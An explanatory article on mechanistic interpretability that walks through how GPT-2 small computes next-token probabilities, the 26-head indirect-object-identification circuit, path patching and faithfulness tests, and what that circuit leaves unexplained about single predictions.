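# Why understanding a mechanism in a small language model does not explain its individual outputs

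## What a language model computes and what explaining one output would require

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary". The model is tiny by present standards and its weights are public, so anyone with a laptop can record every number it computes in making this prediction.

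Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain such numbers in terms a person can follow, have studied this model for years. The Mary sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, which traced the choice between the two names to 26 of the model's attention heads. But nobody can fully explain the probabilities the model gives for this one sentence.

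### From fourteen tokens to a list of probabilities

Before the model runs, a small program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows that GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The Mary sentence has 14, including the comma. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and a second table supplies a vector for the token's position. The sum of the two is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The model predicts the next word from the last of the sentence's 14 vectors, at "to".

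Twelve layers then update these vectors. Write x with a subscript i for the vector at position i, and a superscript l for its value after layer l. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, slightly simplified, each layer does this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{Attn}^{l,h}_i$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

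Both steps only add. A later part can cancel what an earlier part wrote, but only by adding its opposite.

The first step is attention. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and heads are the only parts of the model that move anything between positions. Each head computes

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

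The attention weights a are positive numbers that sum to one over the positions up to and including the current one. The 64 is the internal width of a head. The matrix W_QK determines where the head attends by scoring the current position's vector against every available one, and the matrix W_OV determines what the head copies from there. The current position therefore affects how much each source contributes, but not the content of that contribution. At the final "to", a head that puts most of its weight on "Mary", and whose W_OV matrix copies names, adds a vector that raises the score of "Mary". The same head would raise the score of "John" if it put most of its weight there instead.

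The second step is the MLP layer, which processes each position separately through thousands of neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{3072} g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron compares the vector with its own input pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function g, and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the value of g. (The formula omits some constant terms.) MLP layers are hard to analyze because g is nonlinear. If g were linear, the whole layer would reduce to a single matrix.

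One more operation belongs in all of these formulas. Before any attention or MLP layer reads the residual stream, and again before the final output, layer normalisation rescales the vector:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, the effect of what one part of the model adds to the vector depends a little on what every other part added.

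After the twelfth layer a last matrix W_U turns the vector at "to" into 50,257 logits, the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities:

$$\ell = \text{LN}(x_{14}^{12})\, W_U, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

Because each layer only adds its output to the vector it receives, the logit of "Mary" is a sum of 157 terms, apart from some constants. There is one term for the starting vector, one for each of the 144 heads and one for each of the 12 MLP layers. The sum is exact if we treat the final standard deviation as fixed. It shows how much each part raised or lowered the logit, but not why the part produced that output.

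Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists GPT-2 small as having 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, 3,072 neurons per MLP layer (36,864 in total) and vectors of 768 numbers. The *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, puts the total at 124,439,808 parameters, with 56.7 million in the MLP layers, 38.6 million in the token table (which doubles as W_U), 28.3 million in attention, and under a million in everything else. OpenAI first gave a total of 117 million and later called that an error, and figures around 85 million leave out the lookup tables. For the Mary sentence alone, the model computes 15,120 attention weights and 516,096 neuron activations.

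### Taking the model apart

Half a million activations are too many to read one by one, so researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. One simple circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers that together continue repeated phrases. If "James Bond" occurs early in a text, the pair raises the score of "Bond" after the next "James".

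Researchers can test whether a part belongs to a circuit by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or an average to see what depends on it. For example, they might set a single head's output at the final "to" to zero and check whether "Mary" still scores higher than "John". The choice of replacement matters. In an example from Nanda, an output always lies between 100 and 102, so later layers may rely on it as a constant, and zeroing it can break everything at once. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used averages over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. These averages remove the information about which name a head carries but preserve the fact that it carries a name.

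Patching means replacing a part's output with its output on another input, to see what information it carries. For example, a researcher can save one head's output from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, insert it into the run in which John gives the drink, and check whether the answer moves from "Mary" towards "John". If it does, the head's output carried something about who the giver was. The result always depends on the pair of inputs. Both of these sentences call for a name at the end, so swapping outputs between them cannot show why the model expects a name there.

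Attention heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but they may be the wrong ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of them respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers would like to list features instead, which are directions or units in a model's activations that each stand for one human-understandable property, such as "this text is Python code".

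The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept more than two, so they could not all be at right angles to each other. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature also produces a faint trace of its neighbours. The network can still recover the features because rare ones seldom occur together and the non-linear function at its output filters out small traces.

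That demonstration used a toy model, so we can only infer how far it applies to GPT-2. The inference is plausible because GPT-2's residual stream has only 768 numbers with which to distinguish some 50,000 tokens, in addition to anything else it represents about the text. If superposition is common, the 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer do not correspond one-to-one with the things the layer represents. For this reason, some researchers train replacement models, which are second networks with sparse, labelled features, and study those instead.

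### Three questions about "Mary"

Sharkey and colleagues describe one older line of research as driven by the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" They trace mechanistic interpretability to a different question, "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" The first question is ambiguous. It can mean why the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", or why it produced its entire list of probabilities. People use the word "explanation" for accounts of all three things: a general behaviour, a contrast between two words, and one complete output.

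The contrast between two candidate tokens is usually measured by the logit difference, which is one token's score minus the other's. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens contains many near-equivalents that compete for the same probability, and explaining the score of "Mary" alone would mix up grammar, meaning and word frequency. Asking why one token scored higher than one rival removes most of these complications from the explanation, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, although they remain in the model.

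The first two columns below come from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that exposes the internals of models like GPT-2. The demo prints the top ten predictions for a sentence similar to the Mary sentence, except that John is now named first and gives a bottle of milk. The text again stops at "to". The last column is a calculation of what the softmax would give if the logits of both names were 3 lower and all the others stayed the same.

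| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability with both names 3 logits lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 70.07% | 12.0% |
| the | 15.38 | 4.67% | 16.0% |
| John | 15.35 | 4.54% | 0.8% |
| them | 15.25 | 4.11% | 14.1% |
| his | 14.84 | 2.73% | 9.4% |
| her | 14.06 | 1.24% | 4.3% |
| a | 13.54 | 0.74% | 2.5% |
| their | 13.52 | 0.73% | 2.5% |
| Jesus | 13.13 | 0.49% | 1.7% |
| him | 12.97 | 0.42% | 1.4% |

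The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 2.74 in both cases. In the first, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70%, but in the second, "Mary" ranks third, behind "the" and "them". A perfect explanation of the 2.74 would fit both cases equally well, so it cannot explain the 70%. In the first case, the runner-up is "the", narrowly ahead of "John", and the logit difference between the two names doesn't capture whatever makes the model rank a name above an article.

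The behaviour is the same contrast averaged over many sentences. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The right name received only 49% of the probability on average, and the rest went to other tokens, even though the sentences were designed to have one obvious answer.

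An average also hides how much the result varies between sentences. TransformerLens reports a mean difference of 3.55 across eight prompts. For "When Dan and Sid went to the shops, Sid gave an apple to", the right answer leads by 1.72, or odds of under 6 to 1. When Dan gives the apple instead, "Sid" leads by 5.28, or nearly 200 to 1. Researchers judge circuits by faithfulness, which is how closely they reproduce the full model's behaviour, and Wang and colleagues measure it by comparing averages. A circuit that gave 3.50 on both of these prompts would match the model's average exactly but give the wrong difference for each.

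Researchers sometimes design a dataset so that averaging over it cancels an effect they are not studying. For example, the bias in GPT-2 small's final layer normalisation raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" in every sentence. Researchers studying how the model tells giver from receiver can remove this effect from their average by using each sentence twice, with the names swapped the second time. The effect is still present in each individual sentence, where it multiplies the odds of "John" over "Mary" by about 2.7.

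An average result may also reflect several mechanisms rather than one. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Across three models, only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. For the name task in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs did. Six pairs had one circuit that worked on the other variant, and one pair had none. A one-way result may just mean that one mechanism contains the other, so these counts do not prove that each variant has its own mechanism.

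In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta. They found one, with faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means a match with the full model. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. So a single circuit can have a high average score even if it combines two different mechanisms, and the score doesn't identify which of them produced the answer to a given prompt.

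Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, search for circuits that explain a model's output on a single input. Using standard search methods limited to 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, they found that a circuit for the name task recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance over the dataset, while circuits built for individual sentences recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute the gap to the search, because estimates of a connection's importance are noisy on one input and averaging over many inputs reduces the noise. Their improved search does better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, circuits with 1.3% of a model's connections recover about 60% of its performance on a question. But performance there is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, so each circuit still explains a contrast between options, even though it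 is built for a single input.

A full account of one output has to cover the whole list of probabilities. For the milk sentence, that means explaining why "Mary" gets 70%, why "the" and "them" get about as much as "John", and why "Jesus" gets as much as it does. Since the probabilities sum to one, there are 50,256 independent numbers to account for. A sensible standard would set a tolerance rather than require exact values. The ten tokens in the table hold 89.7% of the probability, so explaining those ten numbers would cover most of it. A full account would have to include the parts that make the model expect a person, an article or a pronoun, the MLP layers and normalisation steps those parts work through, and the standing biases that a well-designed experiment cancels out. It would also have to be something other than the calculation itself, since running the model reproduces all 50,257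 probabilities exactly without explaining any of them.

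## The 26 attention heads that choose a name in GPT-2 small

In the Mary sentence, John gives something to Mary, so Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues therefore called the task indirect object identification. In all of their sentences, an opening clause introduces two people, a main clause repeats one of them as the giver or speaker, and the text stops where the other name belongs. One rule solves every such sentence: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

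The team wanted a task with a rule like this. In a companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, they call their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they picked a behaviour they expected to be able to explain. They warn that this behaviour is probably not representative of what language models do.

A typical sentence from the 15 templates is "Then, Anna and Paul had a long argument, and afterwards Anna said to". Each template has two versions, one for each order of the names in the opening clause. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each is a single token, so that words keep their positions from one sentence to the next. The circuit explains the model's mean logit difference of 3.56 on these sentences, but not the average probability of 49% that the model gives the right name.

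The model's rare failures cluster around certain names. For *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million sentences that the templates allow when the giver's name comes first. The wrong name scored higher in 1.35% of them. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the mean logit difference is only 0.02, so the two names score almost equally on average.

### Path patching

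If patching one head lowers the logit difference, that head may have raised the score of "Mary" directly, or it may have supplied information to a later head that did. Wang and colleagues invented path patching to tell these cases apart. It measures the effect of a single head on one target, either the final residual stream or an input to a later head.

The method needs a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats there, so the sentence has no obvious answer. The researcher then runs the model four times:

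1. Run it on the three-name sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the Mary sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the Mary sentence again, but give the sender its output from run 1 and hold every other head at its output from run 2. Let the MLP layers and normalisation steps compute as usual. Record the value that the target would take.
4. Run it on the Mary sentence once more, replace only the target's value with the recorded one, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

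In run 3, the other heads cannot pass on the change, so the sender can affect the target only directly or through MLP layers. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. If the logit difference drops a lot, the link from sender to target matters for telling the two names apart.

The three unrelated names are essential, as the team learned from a mistake described in the companion post. At first they ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary task sentences, and ablating the heads that detect a repeated name seemed to do very little. Because every one of those sentences repeats a name, the averages still carried the information that some name was repeated, though not which one, and later heads could use that.

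Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, later extended the method to any set of paths through a network. They note that it shows which parts matter for a behaviour but not what those parts compute. Wang and colleagues therefore needed both a patching result to find each class of heads and a separate test of what those heads do.

### Working back from the output

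They started at the output, patching the path from each of the 144 heads in turn to the final residual stream. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.) At the final "to", these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name movers.

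Two tests support the guess. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. In the second test, the researchers simulated a head that attends only to one name by multiplying the residual stream at that name, taken just after the first MLP layer, by the head's W_OV matrix and then by W_U. The name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. So these heads copy names because of their weights, whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

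Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. These negative name movers also attend to the right name, but they lower its score. When the researchers flipped the sign of W_OV, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Head 10.7 alone makes the wrong answer about seven times more likely, according to TransformerLens. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when the obvious name is wrong.

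Copying explains the output only if something makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head computes its attention score from a query at the current position and a key at the source position. The keys at "Mary" and the first "John" cannot encode which name will be repeated, because neither name has occurred twice by then and the model cannot look ahead. The information must therefore be in the query at the final "to".

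Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries to identify heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The four heads normally suppress the name movers' attention to the giver, who is the subject of the main clause, so they were named S-inhibition heads.

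These heads could steer the name movers in two ways. They could pass on the giver's name, in effect "avoid John", which the researchers call the token signal. Or they could pass on where that name first occurred, in effect "avoid the place after 'and'", which they call the position signal. To separate the two, the team ran the model on altered sentences and patched the four heads' outputs from those runs into the original run. Swapping the names in the opening clause reverses the position signal, because the first "John" now stands where "Mary" stood, and leaves the token signal intact. Replacing both names with random ones does the opposite: the position signal survives and the token signal becomes useless. Combining such changes gave six conditions, with these mean logit differences:

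| Name in the token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| The giver (original) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The receiver (reversed) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the table well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

Here s_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and s_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The formula misses the six measured values by about 0.28 on average. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name, and reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John".

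The S-inhibition heads get the position signal from heads that act at the second "John". Wang and colleagues found four such heads by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, the vectors they copy. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token after the first "John". They behave like induction heads, which predict "Bond" after "James" if "James Bond" appeared earlier. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which label each position with the token before it. Wang and colleagues found two of these, 2.2 and 4.11, by path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went".

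The team tested these roles outside the name task by giving the model sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after the earlier copy, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting it.

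In the name task, though, the induction heads' output indicates the position of the first "John" rather than predicting "went" again, which would be useless. When the researchers patched in outputs from the induction and duplicate-token heads that carried an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop.

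Wang and colleagues suspected that the position signal consists of the distance between the two mentions of "John", but they did not establish this. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of a large set. They found three features in layer 5 that mattered for the task, and all three responded to whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and".

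They then checked this without the autoencoder, by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In one experiment, the outputs came from sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. In the other experiment, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%. Under the distance hypothesis, these results should be roughly reversed. The explanation of even this well-tested circuit therefore included a wrong guess about a central part, which was corrected two years later with a different method.

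The full membership of the circuit, from a table in the 2022 paper's appendix, is as follows.

| Class | Heads | Number | Attention in the Mary sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2 | from "went" to the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3 | from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4 | from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 | from the final "to" to the second "John" |
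| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 | from the final "to" to "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 2 | from the final "to" to "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 8 | from the final "to" to various names |

The largest class among the 26 heads, the backup name movers, mostly takes over when Wang and colleagues remove the regular name movers. The evidence is thinner for heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which affect the S-inhibition heads' keys rather than their values. Their attention is diffuse (5.8 puts less than 0.1 on "went"), and 0.10 did not stand out on the random tokens. Which heads belong to the circuit is also partly a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues chose a cut-off of 2% of the effect for the backup heads, which they call arbitrary, and they counted 28 heads in the abstract of a workshop version.

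### The Mary sentence from first layer to last

The search worked backwards through the model, but the steps here follow the order in which the model runs. At "went", the previous-token heads attend to "John" and record that "John" came just before. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads detect the repeat indirectly, by attending to "went" because the record there matches the current token. Both the duplicate-token and induction heads then write into the residual stream at the second "John" that this name has already appeared, and that it appeared after "and". This completes the first step of the rule, which is to find the names and detect the repeat.

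The second step discards "John" by shifting attention away from the name, which no head erases. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy the position signal and the name into the residual stream at "to". The name movers in layers 9 and 10 compute their queries from that stream, so they attend less to both mentions of "John" and more to "Mary".

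In the third step, the name movers copy "Mary" and raise its logit. The negative name movers in layers 10 and 11 also attend to "Mary" and cancel part of the increase. The remaining increase, plus smaller contributions from the rest of the model, gives "Mary" its lead over "John".

A TransformerLens demo checks this order of events with a different method. It takes pairs of sentences that differ only in who gives, and patches the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, patching affects the output only at the second mention of the giver. The effect moves to the final "to" at layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are. The demo also applies the final readout to the residual stream after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. No useful preference for the right name appears until layer 7, and nearly all of it comes from the attention heads in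 layer 9. Attention in layers 10 and 11 weakens the preference on balance, which is consistent with the two negative heads being in those layers.

### How well the circuit reproduces the behaviour

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, and also every circuit head at positions where it has no role in the account. Each ablated head got its average output over three-name sentences from the same template. The MLP layers kept running as usual. The mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, a gap of 0.46, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's performance on this measure. As odds, 3.56 is about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name and 3.10 is about 22 to 1. (The appendix table gives 2.62 for what should be the same intact circuit, which would make it 74%.)

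A simpler circuit with 13 heads, which the team built for comparison, comes within 0.1 of the whole model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit does. It has no backup or negative heads and only two heads each from the induction and duplicate-token classes. One likely reason it comes closer is that the negative heads lower the 26-head circuit's score, which rises to 4.07 without them, higher than the whole model's. A faithfulness score therefore can't show that a circuit contains everything the model uses, and the 26-head circuit failed the hardest tests of whether it does.

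The 87% also depends on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the measurement with small changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). The score rose substantially when they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads. The version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues drew, with particular connections at particular positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Using outputs from individual three-name sentences instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position.

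Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Calculating the ratio for each sentence and then averaging the ratios gives a substantially higher percentage.

In the discussion under the companion post, one of the team reports much lower figures from causal scrubbing, a method that replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. With all MLP layers left unconstrained, the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference. A stricter version, which also specified how the heads connect to each other and to the MLP layers, kept 22%. The 87% is best read as a score for one contrast under one kind of ablation, rather than as the fraction of the mechanism that anyone understands.

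Minimality is the opposite concern, that a circuit may contain heads it doesn't need. Simply removing one head at a time would be misleading, because several heads do similar jobs and the others can cover for the missing one. For each head v, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for some set K of other heads such that, with K already gone, removing v changes the score:

$$\left| F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \right|$$

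C is the circuit and F is its mean logit difference. For example, once the other two duplicate-token heads have been removed, removing head 0.1 lowers F from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop equal to 37% of the model's original 3.56. The change was at least 1% for every head, but barely more for some, such as backup head 9.0, whose removal lowers F from 0.45 to 0.41.

This test is lenient because the researcher may choose a different K for each head and a change in either direction counts. Head 9.6 passes even though removing it after the other two name movers raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

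In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter standard to connections. They added random paths to a circuit and measured the effect of removing a piece of one. They counted a connection in the original circuit as unnecessary if removing it had no greater effect. The name circuit contains unnecessary connections by this standard. This is compatible with the earlier result, because every head can matter even if some connections between heads don't. The circuit also failed their equivalence test, which requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often across sentences.

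### Why it was an advance

Before this paper, researchers had mostly either explained simple behaviours in very small models or given broad descriptions of complicated behaviours in larger ones. Wang and colleagues took a behaviour that a real language model had learned from ordinary text and traced it from the input sentence to the output. They assigned a specific function to most of the heads, tested many of those functions on other inputs, and published numerical criteria that their circuit only partly met. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

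The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by picking the one that doesn't repeat, repeating both names should cause errors. The team added a short sentence that names the receiver again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but one researcher came up with them after only an hour of thought.

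Other methods have since found many of the same heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes an automated search that splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the network. Its first pass found all three name movers, both negative name movers and three of the backups, although the search did not fully match the 2022 circuit. The main heads are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of path patching.

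Some of these heads also do the same work in other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the circuit overlaps substantially with the one for a task about coloured objects, in which the model must also select one item from several in the text. Preliminary checks on number comparison and capital cities showed almost no overlap. The circuit seems to choose among candidates already in the text, which is broader than choosing names but still far from general.

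Researchers still use the 26 heads as a reference. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) groups GPT-2 small's heads by their activity on ordinary text and scores the groups against the seven classes. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library with thirteen algorithms for finding circuits. Its developers have so far validated seven of them only on this task in GPT-2. Miller and colleagues warn against treating such a circuit as the correct answer. An algorithm that uses a different kind of ablation may search for a different circuit, so a mismatch with the 26 heads is not necessarily an error.

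## What the name circuit leaves unexplained in a single prediction

Given the Mary sentence, GPT-2 small assigns a probability to each of 50,257 tokens, with "Mary" ranked highest. The 26-head circuit explains a small part of this output well, namely how the repeated "John" turns attention towards "Mary" at the final "to". But it leaves out about half of the probability, most of the model's weights and much of the variation between sentences. Some of the evidence for the circuit also depends on experimental choices that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently.

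### The other half of the probability

A mean logit difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1. If the two names were the only options, the right one would get about 97% of the probability at those odds. On average it gets 49%. Both figures are correct, because the probability of "Mary" is a product:

$$p(\text{Mary}) = \big[p(\text{Mary}) + p(\text{John})\big] \times \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{Mary}) + p(\text{John})}$$

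The first factor is the probability that the next word is either name, and the second is the probability of "Mary" given that the next word is one of the two. For the milk sentence they are 74.6% and 93.9%, which multiply to 70.1%. The logit difference determines the second factor exactly but gives no information about the first, so the circuit explains the 93.9%. The name movers probably contribute to the 74.6% too, since they raise "Mary" relative to every other word in the vocabulary, but the logit difference can't show how much because it only compares the two names.

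The ablation method also hides the first factor, so the experiments never tested why the model expects a name at all. Wang and colleagues replaced each removed head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and those sentences also need a person at the end. If a head responds to "gave a drink to" by making names in general more likely, it does so in both kinds of sentence, and the average that replaces its output preserves that effect.

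Miller and colleagues treat this as a decision the researcher has to make. Ablating with zeros brings the mechanism that makes the model output a name into the circuit, and ablating with averages leaves it out. They show the same ambiguity in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a hand-written program, so how it works is known. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information about position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, so it is also correct to leave the connection out.

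A stricter test compares whole lists of probabilities, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They used the KL divergence between the model's list M and the circuit's list C:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_k p^M_k \log \frac{p^M_k}{p^C_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the lists match. For scale, lowering the logits of both names in the milk sentence by 3, which cuts "Mary" from 70% to 12%, gives a divergence of 1.0 with natural logarithms. Over a million pairings of a test sentence with a replacement sentence, the name circuit's divergence averaged 5.15, with a worst case of 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that some parts outside the circuit only matter when romantic objects appear.

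Their test is harsh because it gives every ablated connection its value from one randomly chosen sentence, often with a different place and object. The circuit's output therefore also contains traces of that sentence. But this can't be the whole explanation. They ran the same test on a GPT-2 small circuit for another task, in which the model has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. That circuit averaged 2.09 and never went above 5.31, and even in its ten worst cases its top prediction matched the model's.

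### Most of the weights

Each attention head in GPT-2 small has four matrices of 768 by 64 numbers, or about 197,000 parameters. This figure can be used to calculate the circuit's share of the model's parameters.

| Part of the model | Parameters | Share | Treatment in the faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 5.1 million | 4.1% | active where the circuit uses them |
| The other 118 heads | 23.2 million | 18.7% | replaced by averages |
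| MLP layers | 56.7 million | 45.5% | left running |
| Token table | 38.6 million | 31.0% | left as it is |
| Position table and normalisation | 0.8 million | 0.7% | left as they are |

Parameter counts don't measure how important a component is. Excluding the two lookup tables, the circuit's 26 heads hold 6% of the model's parameters and the MLP layers hold two thirds. Wang and colleagues instead count combinations of a head and a token position, and the circuit uses 1.1% of them.

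The researchers did not intervene on MLP layers, normalisation or embeddings in their main experiments. In an appendix, they report that knocking out the first MLP layer alone makes the wrong name more likely than the right one. Knocking out any other single MLP layer has little effect, but knocking out all eleven later layers together lowers the mean logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, which makes the wrong name about three times as likely as the right one.

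The model can therefore do without any one of the eleven later layers, but not without all of them at once. The layers may perform the same function. Or the name movers may stop functioning when the vectors they read are so far from normal, in which case almost any behaviour would have broken. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, and Wang and colleagues left the question to future work. The circuit's faithfulness score of 87% depends on all twelve layers running as usual. The test that showed the name movers copying names also depends on the first layer, because it starts from the residual stream after that layer.

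The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers by attending from the final "to" to the second "John". Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the queries behind this attention and found none with a significant direct effect. They list the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns among the things they do not understand.

### Backup heads and completeness

When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads credited with most of the copying, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They identified eight of these and named them backup name movers.

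Before the removal, four of the eight heads behaved much like weaker name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. One preferred the first "John", and one attended to the second "John" and lowered its score. After the removal, the negative name movers lowered the right name's score less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

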